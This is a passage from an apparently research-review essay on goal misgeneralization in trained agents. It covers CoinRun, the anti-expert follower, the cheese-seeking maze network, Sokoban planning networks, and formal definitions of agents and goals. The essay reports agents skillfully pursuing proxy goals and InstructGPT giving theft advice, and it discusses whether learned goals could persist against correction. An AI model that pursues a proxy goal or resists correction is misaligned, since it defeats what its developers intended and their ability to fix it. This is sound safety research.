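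The agent's mistake may also not have been purely one of goals. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert agent for help whenever it was unsure of its next move. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking for help at random moments worked better.

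Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers to decide when the expert should take over. The controller that received the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The controller that received only the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was in view and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins were often found. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state seems not to represent the coin at all.

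If so, the agent had never learned to pick out coins, so it didn't notice the coin and then choose the wall over it. What it lacked was arguably a skill. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises a related problem for agents that set themselves targets. Judging whether a target is worth pursuing requires knowing whether and how the agent could reach it, so better judgment reduces both goal failures and capability failures. Goals and capabilities are useful as separate axes for describing behavior, but one gap in what an agent has learned can affect both.

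### How cheap the cure was

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun failure is too fragile to matter. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents got much better at going for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind team repeated the experiment with a different training method and found that an even milder change was enough. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere in a level.

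This counts against a crude version of the argument for misalignment, that a network is unlikely to learn the intended goal because so many other goals fit its training. Countless strange rules would fit the 2% of levels with a moved coin and still fail on new levels. The agents learned to go for the coin anyway, presumably because that rule was easier for the network to learn.

The sceptic might add that even the worst agents responded somewhat to the coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated they would if they couldn't see it. Other results suggest this effect is small. The DeepMind agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that pressed right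 and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. They think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes could account for the difference. In one level, the agent repeatedly jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

The share of training levels that must separate the goal from the proxy to prevent goal misgeneralization also depends on the task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small maze games and varied this share. In the game where a mouse finds cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough. In the games with cheese in a corner and with keys and chests, agents trained in the ordinary way kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10%.

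A more serious limit on this fix is that someone has to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they suspected the agent was relying on its position. Developers of a more complex system may not know which features have always appeared together in training.

### Searching for the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find those levels automatically. It uses regret, the difference between the best score anyone could get on a level θ and the score that the agent's policy π gets:

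$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and that a mouse which always goes to the corner scores 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest. Its average score is 0.99, so training that only gets within 0.01 of the best average may leave the mouse's behavior unchanged. If an adversary instead chooses the levels to maximize the mouse's regret, it will choose only levels with the cheese away from the corner, where the regret is 1, and the mouse can no longer do well by going to the corner.

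Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in general that a policy that fully pursues the proxy can pass ordinary training if the share of levels that separate the goal from the proxy is no larger than the shortfall in score that the training allows. They also prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret will be within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels. Both proofs assume that the agent can train on the levels that matter and that the reward on those levels is correct.

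Adversaries are less reliable in practice. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels separated the goal from the proxy. The best method, which edited levels and used a program that calculated the highest possible score, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 did. But developers usually can't calculate that score, so they have to estimate it from the agent's own attempts. With estimated scores, this method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game, because the agent rarely did well enough on the important levels to show how much better it could do.

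Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope this remedy will improve as AI does, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding situations that reveal a wrong goal. Growing capabilities would then improve goals, which Soares's argument doesn't allow for. But the remedy still requires correct rewards in the unusual cases that developers are least likely to have thought about.

Other researchers have tried to supply the missing information without rewards from the new situations. Armstrong and colleagues used software to compare 50 new CoinRun levels with the training levels. Most of their method is a trade secret of the company Aligned AI. The software produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin, and a person chose between them by looking at two images. After a further 100,000 steps of training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70%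 of test levels. The standard agent had trained for 200 million steps, so a very small amount of extra training redirected much of the skill. This is less convenient than rewriting a goal slot, but it suggests that goal and skill needn't be tightly bound even when no separate part holds the goal.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 as a supervisor for the cheese maze. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 examples of the agent's runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the agent couldn't tell the cheese from its location. GPT-4 then compared pairs of runs in mazes where the cheese's location varied. They trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to guide the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes. The agents did better in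 seven of ten settings. The method didn't help when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place, because seeking the cheese and seeking its usual location still led to the same behavior in the mazes where training resumed.

By 2026, researchers could partly predict such goals. Brown and Young developed a method that simulates how training changes the value an agent places on each color and shape. They fitted it only to agents trained on one target, but it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two targets in turn. When the second target shared a feature with the first, the agents put much less value on the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then on a red ring might mostly learn to value red things more.

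Another approach is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests that lead to a move. The agent trained in a small grid where the target was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The researchers could tell from the tree that the agent had learned a way through this one layout and not the general goal of reaching the target. The network in Brown and Young's maze agents has 4.8 million parameters, and nobody can read it that way.

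## An agent that followed a bad guide, and how to define a goal from behavior

Researchers usually have to infer a network's goal from its behavior. This can be hard even when the behavior is easy to describe, as with one agent in DeepMind's paper *Goal Misgeneralization*.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) trained the agent to learn from a companion during a game. The agent crosses a simulated landscape full of obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know. It earns a point for the first sphere and for each later one in the right order, and loses a point for each wrong one. The order changes from game to game, and with five spheres a random guess is right one time in 12. In training, the agent was often partnered with a bot that knew the order and might leave partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to repeat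 the route after it had left, though it never earned any reward just for following.

The DeepMind team then replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order and never left. The agent kept following it, getting past the obstacles skillfully but collecting one penalty after another. If the right order is 1-2-3-4-5 and the anti-expert goes 1-3-5-2-4, every sphere after the first is wrong, so an agent that follows it to ten spheres scores 1 − 9 = −8 instead of 10. The real agent did far worse than one that moved at random, and the website for *Goal Misgeneralization* has randomly picked videos of this behavior. The agent also received its past rewards as an input, so it had enough information to notice the problem.

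In another test, the team turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

The team calls the first result goal misgeneralization and the second a capability failure. Both labels sound right, but the first agent could have been trying to visit the spheres in the right order and failed because it couldn't recognize a bad guide. The agent's creators found neurons in it that encode social information and "goal states". But a "goal" in their paper is a sphere, so these neurons don't necessarily represent what the agent is trying to achieve.

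### Capability as what tuning can bring out

The DeepMind team defines capabilities and goals without reference to anything inside the model. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there in little time compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording a prompt or giving the model a little more training. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its untuned behavior is consistent with a different goal.

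The definitions work well for another of the team's examples. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked problems such as "evaluate x + y − 3". Each had two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When they then gave it 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" After the user replied that it was 6, Gopher correctly answered 8. It could do the sum, but its behavior fit the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

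The anti-expert case is less clear. The team lists two capabilities for that agent, crossing the landscape and imitating another agent. But with a bad guide, the intended task also requires finding the order by trial and error. If a little extra training couldn't get the agent to do that, its failure would count as a capability failure under the team's own definition.

The upside-down agent raises the opposite problem. A little training might be enough to make it cope with the flipped view, which would mean it was already capable of the task. Its behavior before that training also perfectly fits the goal "stay near the top of the map", if that counts as a goal. The team avoids this result by accepting only goals that are non-trivial tasks, but someone has to judge which tasks are trivial.

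Someone also has to decide what counts as quick tuning. The team calls its definition provisional and says this question is thorny even for its imaginary flight-booking assistant, which chooses flights using three weights. The team assumes that resetting the weights counts as quick tuning. Under that assumption, the assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, but not the one with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no weight for daytime legs. The question is manageable there only because the assistant keeps its goal in a separate part.

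### Agents and devices

Another approach, used in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018), is to ask which of two kinds of description better explains a system's behavior. A device description gives the system's response to each input, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually does what is best for that goal.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

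Langosco and colleagues use this idea to define goal misgeneralization. For a path τ that a policy takes, they calculate

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d. The weight η is how likely each one seems before anyone has seen the path. The other factor is the probability that an agent pursuing R, or the device d, would take this path. If agents and devices start out equally likely, then

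$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and the agent descriptions explain its paths better, on average, than the device descriptions do.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Any accessible square could be an agent's goal, and the agent descriptions allowed for some mistaken steps. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it. In the results below, smaller numbers in the middle columns mean better explanations.

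| Path | −log p, agents | −log p, devices | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after starting from a new place | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The formula classifies the misdirected policy as an agent with near certainty and gives odds of about 14 to 1 that the broken policy is a device. But the researchers generated these paths from rules, not from a trained network, and the broken policy took random steps unless it crossed the route it had supposedly memorized. The test therefore shows that the formula can distinguish a direct route from a random walk.

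A consistent fault would be harder to classify. If a policy has learned to go straight up to its goal and someone swaps the up and down controls, it will go straight down to the bottom edge. Under the formula, the policy would probably count as an agent with an odd goal, though most people would say its controls were broken.

The formal definition could also count an agent that heads for the right square but is too clumsy to reach it in time, because it earns little reward and still looks like an agent. To exclude it, researchers must also check which reward function best explains its path, which they can do with the same method. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible starting weights for goals are hard to choose.

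Even confidently classifying a system as an agent doesn't imply that it contains a goal or a search. Orseau and colleagues point out that the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well without any search. An observer would still find "it wants to win" a far simpler description than a long list of the network's weights. The classification also depends on the observer, who chooses the starting probabilities and the devices to consider.

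### One choice, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a more basic difficulty for a machine that tries to learn what people want by watching them, given that people make mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

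Suppose that an agent can follow its partner, explore or stand still, and that it always follows. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit this behavior:

| Planner | Reward for following | Reward for exploring | Reward for standing still | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward (R) | 1 | 0 | 0 | follow |
| Takes the lowest reward (−R) | −1 | 0 | 0 | follow |
| Always follows, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | follow |

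The first agent maximizes its reward, the second minimizes it, and the third follows out of habit. An engineer who could replace the reward could tell them apart. If following now earned 0.5, exploring 1 and standing still 0, the first agent would explore, the second would stand still and the third would keep following. This test requires a separate part that holds the reward, such as the reward model in best-of-n selection. The sphere-visiting agent has no known part of that kind.

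A fourth pair matters more for the anti-expert experiment. It combines the intended reward, 1 for exploring and −1 for following, with a planner that wrongly treats every partner as an expert. This agent also follows, so it behaves identically to the first pair's agent, although the first pair describes a goal failure and the fourth a capability failure.

Watching the agent in more situations doesn't remove the ambiguity, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Nor does it help to prefer the simplest explanation. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the policy from them, so the policy can't take many more bits to describe than the simplest pair that produces it. The fixed habit is just the policy with a reward of zero attached, which makes it one of the simplest pairs. The minimizer of −R differs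 from the maximizer of R only by two changes of sign, so they are about equally simple. (This assumes a reasonable language for the descriptions, because a contrived language could make any pair the shortest.)

Yet people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. For example, they would agree that someone who loses at chess was usually trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine would need some too.

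### What other evidence can settle

The theorem applies to observers who can see only an agent's behavior, but AI developers have more information. They know how they trained the agent, and it would be strange if training for reward produced a system that sought the worst outcome as measured by the reverse of that reward. They can also run experiments to distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill.

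Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with their maze-running mice. They checked that mice with low scores could still play the ordinary levels, and they measured how well the mice pursued the proxy in levels where it differed from the intended goal. They never used the proxy in training. In the keys-and-chests game, they couldn't define an exact proxy, so they counted the keys a mouse carried. At most three chests were within reach in the important levels, so a mouse with more than three keys probably put too much weight on collecting them. As scores on the intended goal fell, pursuit of the proxy rose, which is good evidence that the mice could still find their way around.

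Tuning and prompting also help show whether an agent already had a skill. A CoinRun agent started getting the coin more often after very little retraining, so it must already have had most of the necessary skill. But a little training can also supply a small missing skill, such as recognizing a coin. Quick success after tuning therefore shows that little was missing, but not whether the missing part belonged to the goal or to the skill.

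The two labels still matter because they lead to different predictions. If the sphere-visiting agent has the intended goal but judges partners poorly, better judgment would make it leave the anti-expert. If it values following for its own sake, greater skill would make it follow more closely. The agent's creators suggest training it with a wider range of partners, but that could help in either case, so its success wouldn't show which label was right.

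### Flies or black dots

Belrose and Pope think that goals only summarize behavior, so they would not expect a hidden fact to settle the matter. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that snaps at flies. Small black dots in the frog's surroundings are usually flies, so a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies, and natural selection can't favor either aim over the other.

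Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think it is a mistake to assume that the frog has a precise inner aim. On their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to produce AI that does the same.

Rolling black pellets past the frog might not settle the question. If the frog snaps at them, it may have been aiming at dots, or it may want flies and have mistaken the pellets for them. The second reading moves the apparent fault from the frog's goal to its eyesight, much as the agent that wants to follow can be redescribed as one that misjudges its partner. A reductionist doesn't have to choose between the readings, since the frog snaps at the pellets either way.

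The same thing happens with real systems. One program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that the program can be seen as competently pursuing the wrong goal of detecting rulers. But to a doctor, the program is bad at detecting cancer. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, uses this case to argue that a wrong goal often looks like a capability failure in practice, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system with such an obvious fault. Victoria Krakovna, a member of the DeepMind team, told an interviewer that the term "goal misgeneralization" is used "maybe more as a shorthand", because a system might just be following a wrong heuristic.

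Reductionism explains the anti-expert case well. Belrose and Pope predict an AI's goals from the behavior its training data illustrates, and this agent had followed a partner throughout training. But it had also been collecting reward, and following a partner had never conflicted with that before. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it's an open question which of several learned patterns will prevail in an unfamiliar situation. Soares's forecast is about unfamiliar situations, so good behavior in likely ones is not enough to answer him.

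However, Soares's premise about constraints requires a persistent aim, and neither behavioral definition implies that an agent has one. Under the DeepMind team's definition, a goal describes a model's behavior in a particular setting, and the same behavior may fit several goals. An agent that follows a bad guide in one game needn't have anything inside it that would resist correction in another.

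### Why every example fits the claim

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when a system's capabilities generalize successfully but its goal doesn't generalize as desired. Every example therefore shows capabilities generalizing further than the goal, even if such cases are rare.

Suppose researchers put 100 agents in new surroundings, where 70 do what they should, 25 lose their skill and 5 skillfully pursue a wrong goal. A list of goal misgeneralizations would have five entries. The list would be the same if those 25 agents had also done what they should, or if 90 agents had lost their skill instead of 25.

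The DeepMind team's definitions create a further bias. A goal is a task the model does well without tuning, and a capability is a task it does well with at most a little tuning, so every goal is also a capability. A robot that still tries to fetch coffee but can no longer walk doesn't count as having the goal of fetching coffee, because it doesn't do that task well. Under these definitions, capabilities must generalize at least as far as goals, whatever the experimental results.

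Friedl and colleagues' theorem about ambiguous training has a similar limit. It assumes that the agent keeps its skill after the change, so it covers which goal a capable agent might have but not how often agents stay capable.

The way researchers find examples adds another bias. The DeepMind team looked for models that behave badly in a new setting, visibly keep their skills, and do nearly as well as possible at some other task. The team says it designed many of its examples to show goal misgeneralization, so they provide little information about how likely it is.

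In the discussion of the post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a co-author of the paper describes how the team adjusted one of its games. In the game, an agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. The team trained the agent in games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, and tested it in games of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. In early versions, the agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. Other agents moved around almost at random, so the team changed the game until they planned their routes better.

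The team planned to include monsters and shields in a second game too, but removed them because the agent often failed to learn even to collect shields. They instead rewarded the agent for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent kept learning as it played. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The team counts this as goal misgeneralization because chopping as fast as possible had always been rewarding while the agent was still bad at it. In a variant where the team made regrowth impossible, the agent cut down every tree and couldn't recover.

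The published list leaves out some failed attempts, which are also evidence about how often skills and goals fail. In one, the team suspected that a language model trained to summarize news might invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but the author recalls the overall impression as "it does weird stuff", which doesn't describe competent pursuit of a goal.

Two examples, the agent with the anti-expert and InstructGPT, needed no such adjustment. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters may have preferred answers like this one. The problem would then be wrong feedback, not goal misgeneralization. One of the developers guessed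 that the ratings would have varied a lot, which leaves the case undecided.

In a review, Hadshar describes the known examples as "sparse, open to interpretation" and notes that all those found came from demonstrations, not deployed systems. The examples do show that an agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to choose which changes to test in advance and count every result. The DeepMind team suggests varying features in tests that never varied in training and recording what fraction of these changes lead to goal misgeneralization.

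A fair comparison would also have to count agents that keep their goal but lose their skill. Counting them requires a measure of goals that doesn't depend on success. The formula for agents and devices comes closer to this than the definition based on tuning, because an agent that takes some wrong steps can still count as pursuing the right square.

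## Two trained networks opened up: a maze solver and a Sokoban player

Watching an agent may never reveal whether it has a wrong goal or a missing skill. Researchers with access to the network can also read its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an image and choosing a move, and overwrite some of them to see whether the behavior changes. If a network has a separate part that holds its goal, researchers should be able to find it with such edits. They have tried this in detail on two small networks, one that navigates mazes and one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Neither network's design includes a separate objective or a separate search.

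### The cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. During this network's training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

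They looked at about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances together predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the decision square to the cheese. That is clearly better than always guessing "cheese", but it leaves many of the mouse's choices unexplained.

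The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the length of the path. This is odd for a planner, which would weigh the reward against the effort of reaching it and so care about the path, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues think that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese, and that the network has several goals, each active in different circumstances. Belrose and Pope describe trained networks in much the same way.

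The researchers then examined the activations about halfway through the network, which form 128 grids called channels, each 16 by 16 and laid over the maze like a map. In 11 of these channels, the high values moved with the cheese. To check that the rest of the network uses this information, the researchers copied the values in those 11 channels from a run on one maze into a run on another. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the location of the cheese, along with a little other information.

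### Moving the target with one number

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation out of 32,768. They set one point in one cheese channel to a high value, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze.

To measure how well this works, they took the direct route to a chosen square and averaged the probabilities of the correct moves along it:

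$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here n is the number of moves on the route, and pᵢ is the probability that the mouse makes the i-th move correctly. They targeted every square in 13-by-13 mazes without cheese. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These numbers amount to far less than full control of the mouse. If each move on a 20-move route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong move about once in 6,000 attempts, or about once in 1,450 at 0.695. The mouse can still arrive after a detour, though, and the average mixes easy squares with hard ones. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were harder to target than squares near it. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

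They also recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and took the difference as a vector. Subtracting this vector from the activations while the mouse ran made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. If the network stored its goals as two weights, one for cheese and one for the corner, we would expect both adding and subtracting to work for each goal.

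Mini and colleagues say they found redundant, distributed and retargetable goal representations. A more modest reading is that the edits changed what the mouse perceived. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a high value in a cheese channel may simply make the rest of the network respond as if cheese were there. Similarly, throwing a ball can send a dog across a garden without changing what the dog likes. In the planning-agent formula, the edits may have changed the current state s and left R unchanged.

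### A network that learned to plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The network uses a design that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its activations over from one move to the next. It learned to play through reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

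Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether its activations contain a plan. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board. The researchers trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict from those 32 numbers which way the network would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. The probe computes a score for each answer k (up, down, left, right or never),

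$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

and picks the highest. Here g is the list of 32 activations, and w with subscript k is a list of 32 weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The probe did far better than one that saw only the board. When the researchers drew its answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network and found that a probe could predict at least 90% of box pushes 50 moves before they happened.

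A probe can read information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested the plan by editing it. They designed 200 levels where a box could reach a target by a short route or a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its weights for the first push of the long route to the activations at the box. With edits in the third layer, the network took the long route and solved the level 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for edits with random weights. When the two routes were for the player instead of a box, the rate was 98.8%, compared with 27.8% for random weights.

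In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits in hard, ordinary levels. They also trained probes for other things the network might represent, such as which target it would fill next. The table shows how well each probe read the network and how often an edit based on it changed the next move as intended. The F1 score is higher when a probe finds more of the true cases and raises fewer false alarms, and 100 is perfect. The best case counts an edit as a success if any of the alternatives worked.

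| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edit worked, average | Edit worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of player's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to be placed | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to be filled | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The last row comes closest here to testing for a goal slot. If the network kept an entry for its next target and planned from that entry, overwriting it should have redirected the boxes, but it rarely did. The probe was also poor at reading the next target, so the network may store it in a form that such a simple probe can't detect.

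When the researchers stopped editing a bad plan into the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Their edits had changed the plan but not its goal. Soares's argument about constraints depends on goals persisting through interference, and this recovery is a very small example. But the network was only replanning from the current board. It would have recovered in the same way from any other disruption, and there is no sign that it represents the people who edit it.

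### Extra time to think

Researchers can give the network extra time to compute by showing it the same board several times and ignoring its moves. Bush and colleagues found that the network's plan became steadily more accurate over five such steps. In the 2024 study, six steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and levels with long solutions benefited most. On levels the network could solve only with the extra time, its usual mistake without it was to put the first box on a target about four moves too early.

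The network had also learned to gain thinking time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box. It did this mostly at the start of a level, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. While it circled, its plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar moments in other games. Giving it six thinking steps without a penalty removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The researchers also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still, and these often stood still instead of circling.

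The Sokoban network learned to pause before irreversible moves, though nobody had rewarded pausing. Pausing there would help with almost any goal in Sokoban, so this is a modest example of what Soares expects from training on varied tasks.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning procedure from the network's weights. They found that 59 of its 96 channels hold pieces of paths. A high value on a square in one of these channels means that a box (or the player) on that square will move in the channel's direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

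A plan begins as short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets. The weights extend each piece one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until two pieces meet. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so another path can grow. Where two directions conflict on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In one level, the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a path straight through the wall.

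These weights contain part of a transition model, the P of the planning-agent formula, because they encode where each push would take a box. An R is harder to find. In 2024 the team looked for a value attached to each competing plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network didn't search explicitly. In 2025 it argued that a path's strength works somewhat like a value, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the strongest path.

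One experiment tested what this value tracks. Each move reduces the reward, so a network that scored plans correctly would choose the shorter of two paths. The researchers started the network with two half-built paths in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path was missing three squares instead, it chose the shorter one. So the network favors whichever path reaches the target first, regardless of length, and if they tie, whichever arrives with the higher activation. On an ordinary level, where every path starts from nothing, the shorter path nearly always connects first.

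"Connects first" is therefore a proxy for "is short", and so far a harmless one. The preference for short paths comes from how fast paths grow, so for this preference the objective and the search are the same mechanism, with no separate goal slot. To make the network prefer long paths, an engineer would have to alter the growth itself, because there is no score to change.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that such agents therefore exist. Whether it qualifies depends on how strictly one reads the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, which requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective. There is a good case that the network searches, although *Searching for Search* argues that researchers don't really know what counts as search. The case for an explicit objective is weaker because, although eight channels mainly mark the targets,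 what the network does with a target depends on weights throughout the network.

Still, the network has something like a narrow goal slot. The targets are in different places in each level, so the planning procedure has to work with any arrangement of them. Moving a target on the board changes where the boxes go without impairing the network's skill. But nobody has found a part of the network that could be changed to switch the goal from "put boxes on targets" to "keep boxes off targets."

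### When the skill failed first

The Sokoban network also provides an example of a skill failing to carry over. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. In 2024 the researchers replaced its final part with probes so that it could run on larger ones, and it solved some levels with three to four times the area. But it failed on simple zigzag corridors larger than 15 by 15, however much computing time it had.

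The later study found that this happened because the activations that mark a path fade as the path gets longer, which had never mattered on small boards. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could make the activations chaotic. This change strengthened the planning without changing the targets, which is some evidence that the two are partly separate.

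The Sokoban test used larger boards but kept the targets looking the same, so it tested how well the network's skill generalized, not its goal. Since the CoinRun test covered only the goal, neither test can show which of the two generalizes further.

It's also unclear how far the Sokoban results apply elsewhere. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same structures in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man. Earlier work found evidence that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network, looks a few moves ahead, but Bush and colleagues point out that this work didn't investigate whether the network can plan more broadly.

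### The cost of a separate goal

Belrose and Pope's claim that goal slots are inefficient comes from Beren Millidge's post *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). Millidge considers a system whose world model, planner and reward function are separate, so that engineers can replace any of them. Such a system stores knowledge that its present goal doesn't need, and it can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. A network that learns a single task can drop the extra knowledge and use the shortcuts.

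Suppose a world has 1,024 situations with four possible actions in each. A table of the best action for one goal needs two bits per situation, or 2,048 bits. A table of where each action leads needs ten bits for each of 4,096 entries, or 40,960 bits. For a single goal, the table of best actions is 20 times smaller, and looking up an action is also much faster than searching for one.

But every new goal needs another table of actions. An agent with the full model needs only a reusable search program and ten bits to specify each new situation as its goal. With more than about 20 goals, the model takes less space than the action tables. Real worlds have regularities that shrink both kinds of table, so the actual threshold could be almost any number, but storing the goal separately clearly saves more space as training includes more goals.

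Millidge allows that separation can happen. The post describes full separation as one end of a range, and where a system falls on that range depends on what limits it. Belrose and Pope add in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from parts trained separately. That is true, but a network trained as a whole can still have parts. Animals have hearts and livers, even though evolution never assembled animals from separately evolved organs.

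### Habits and search at run time

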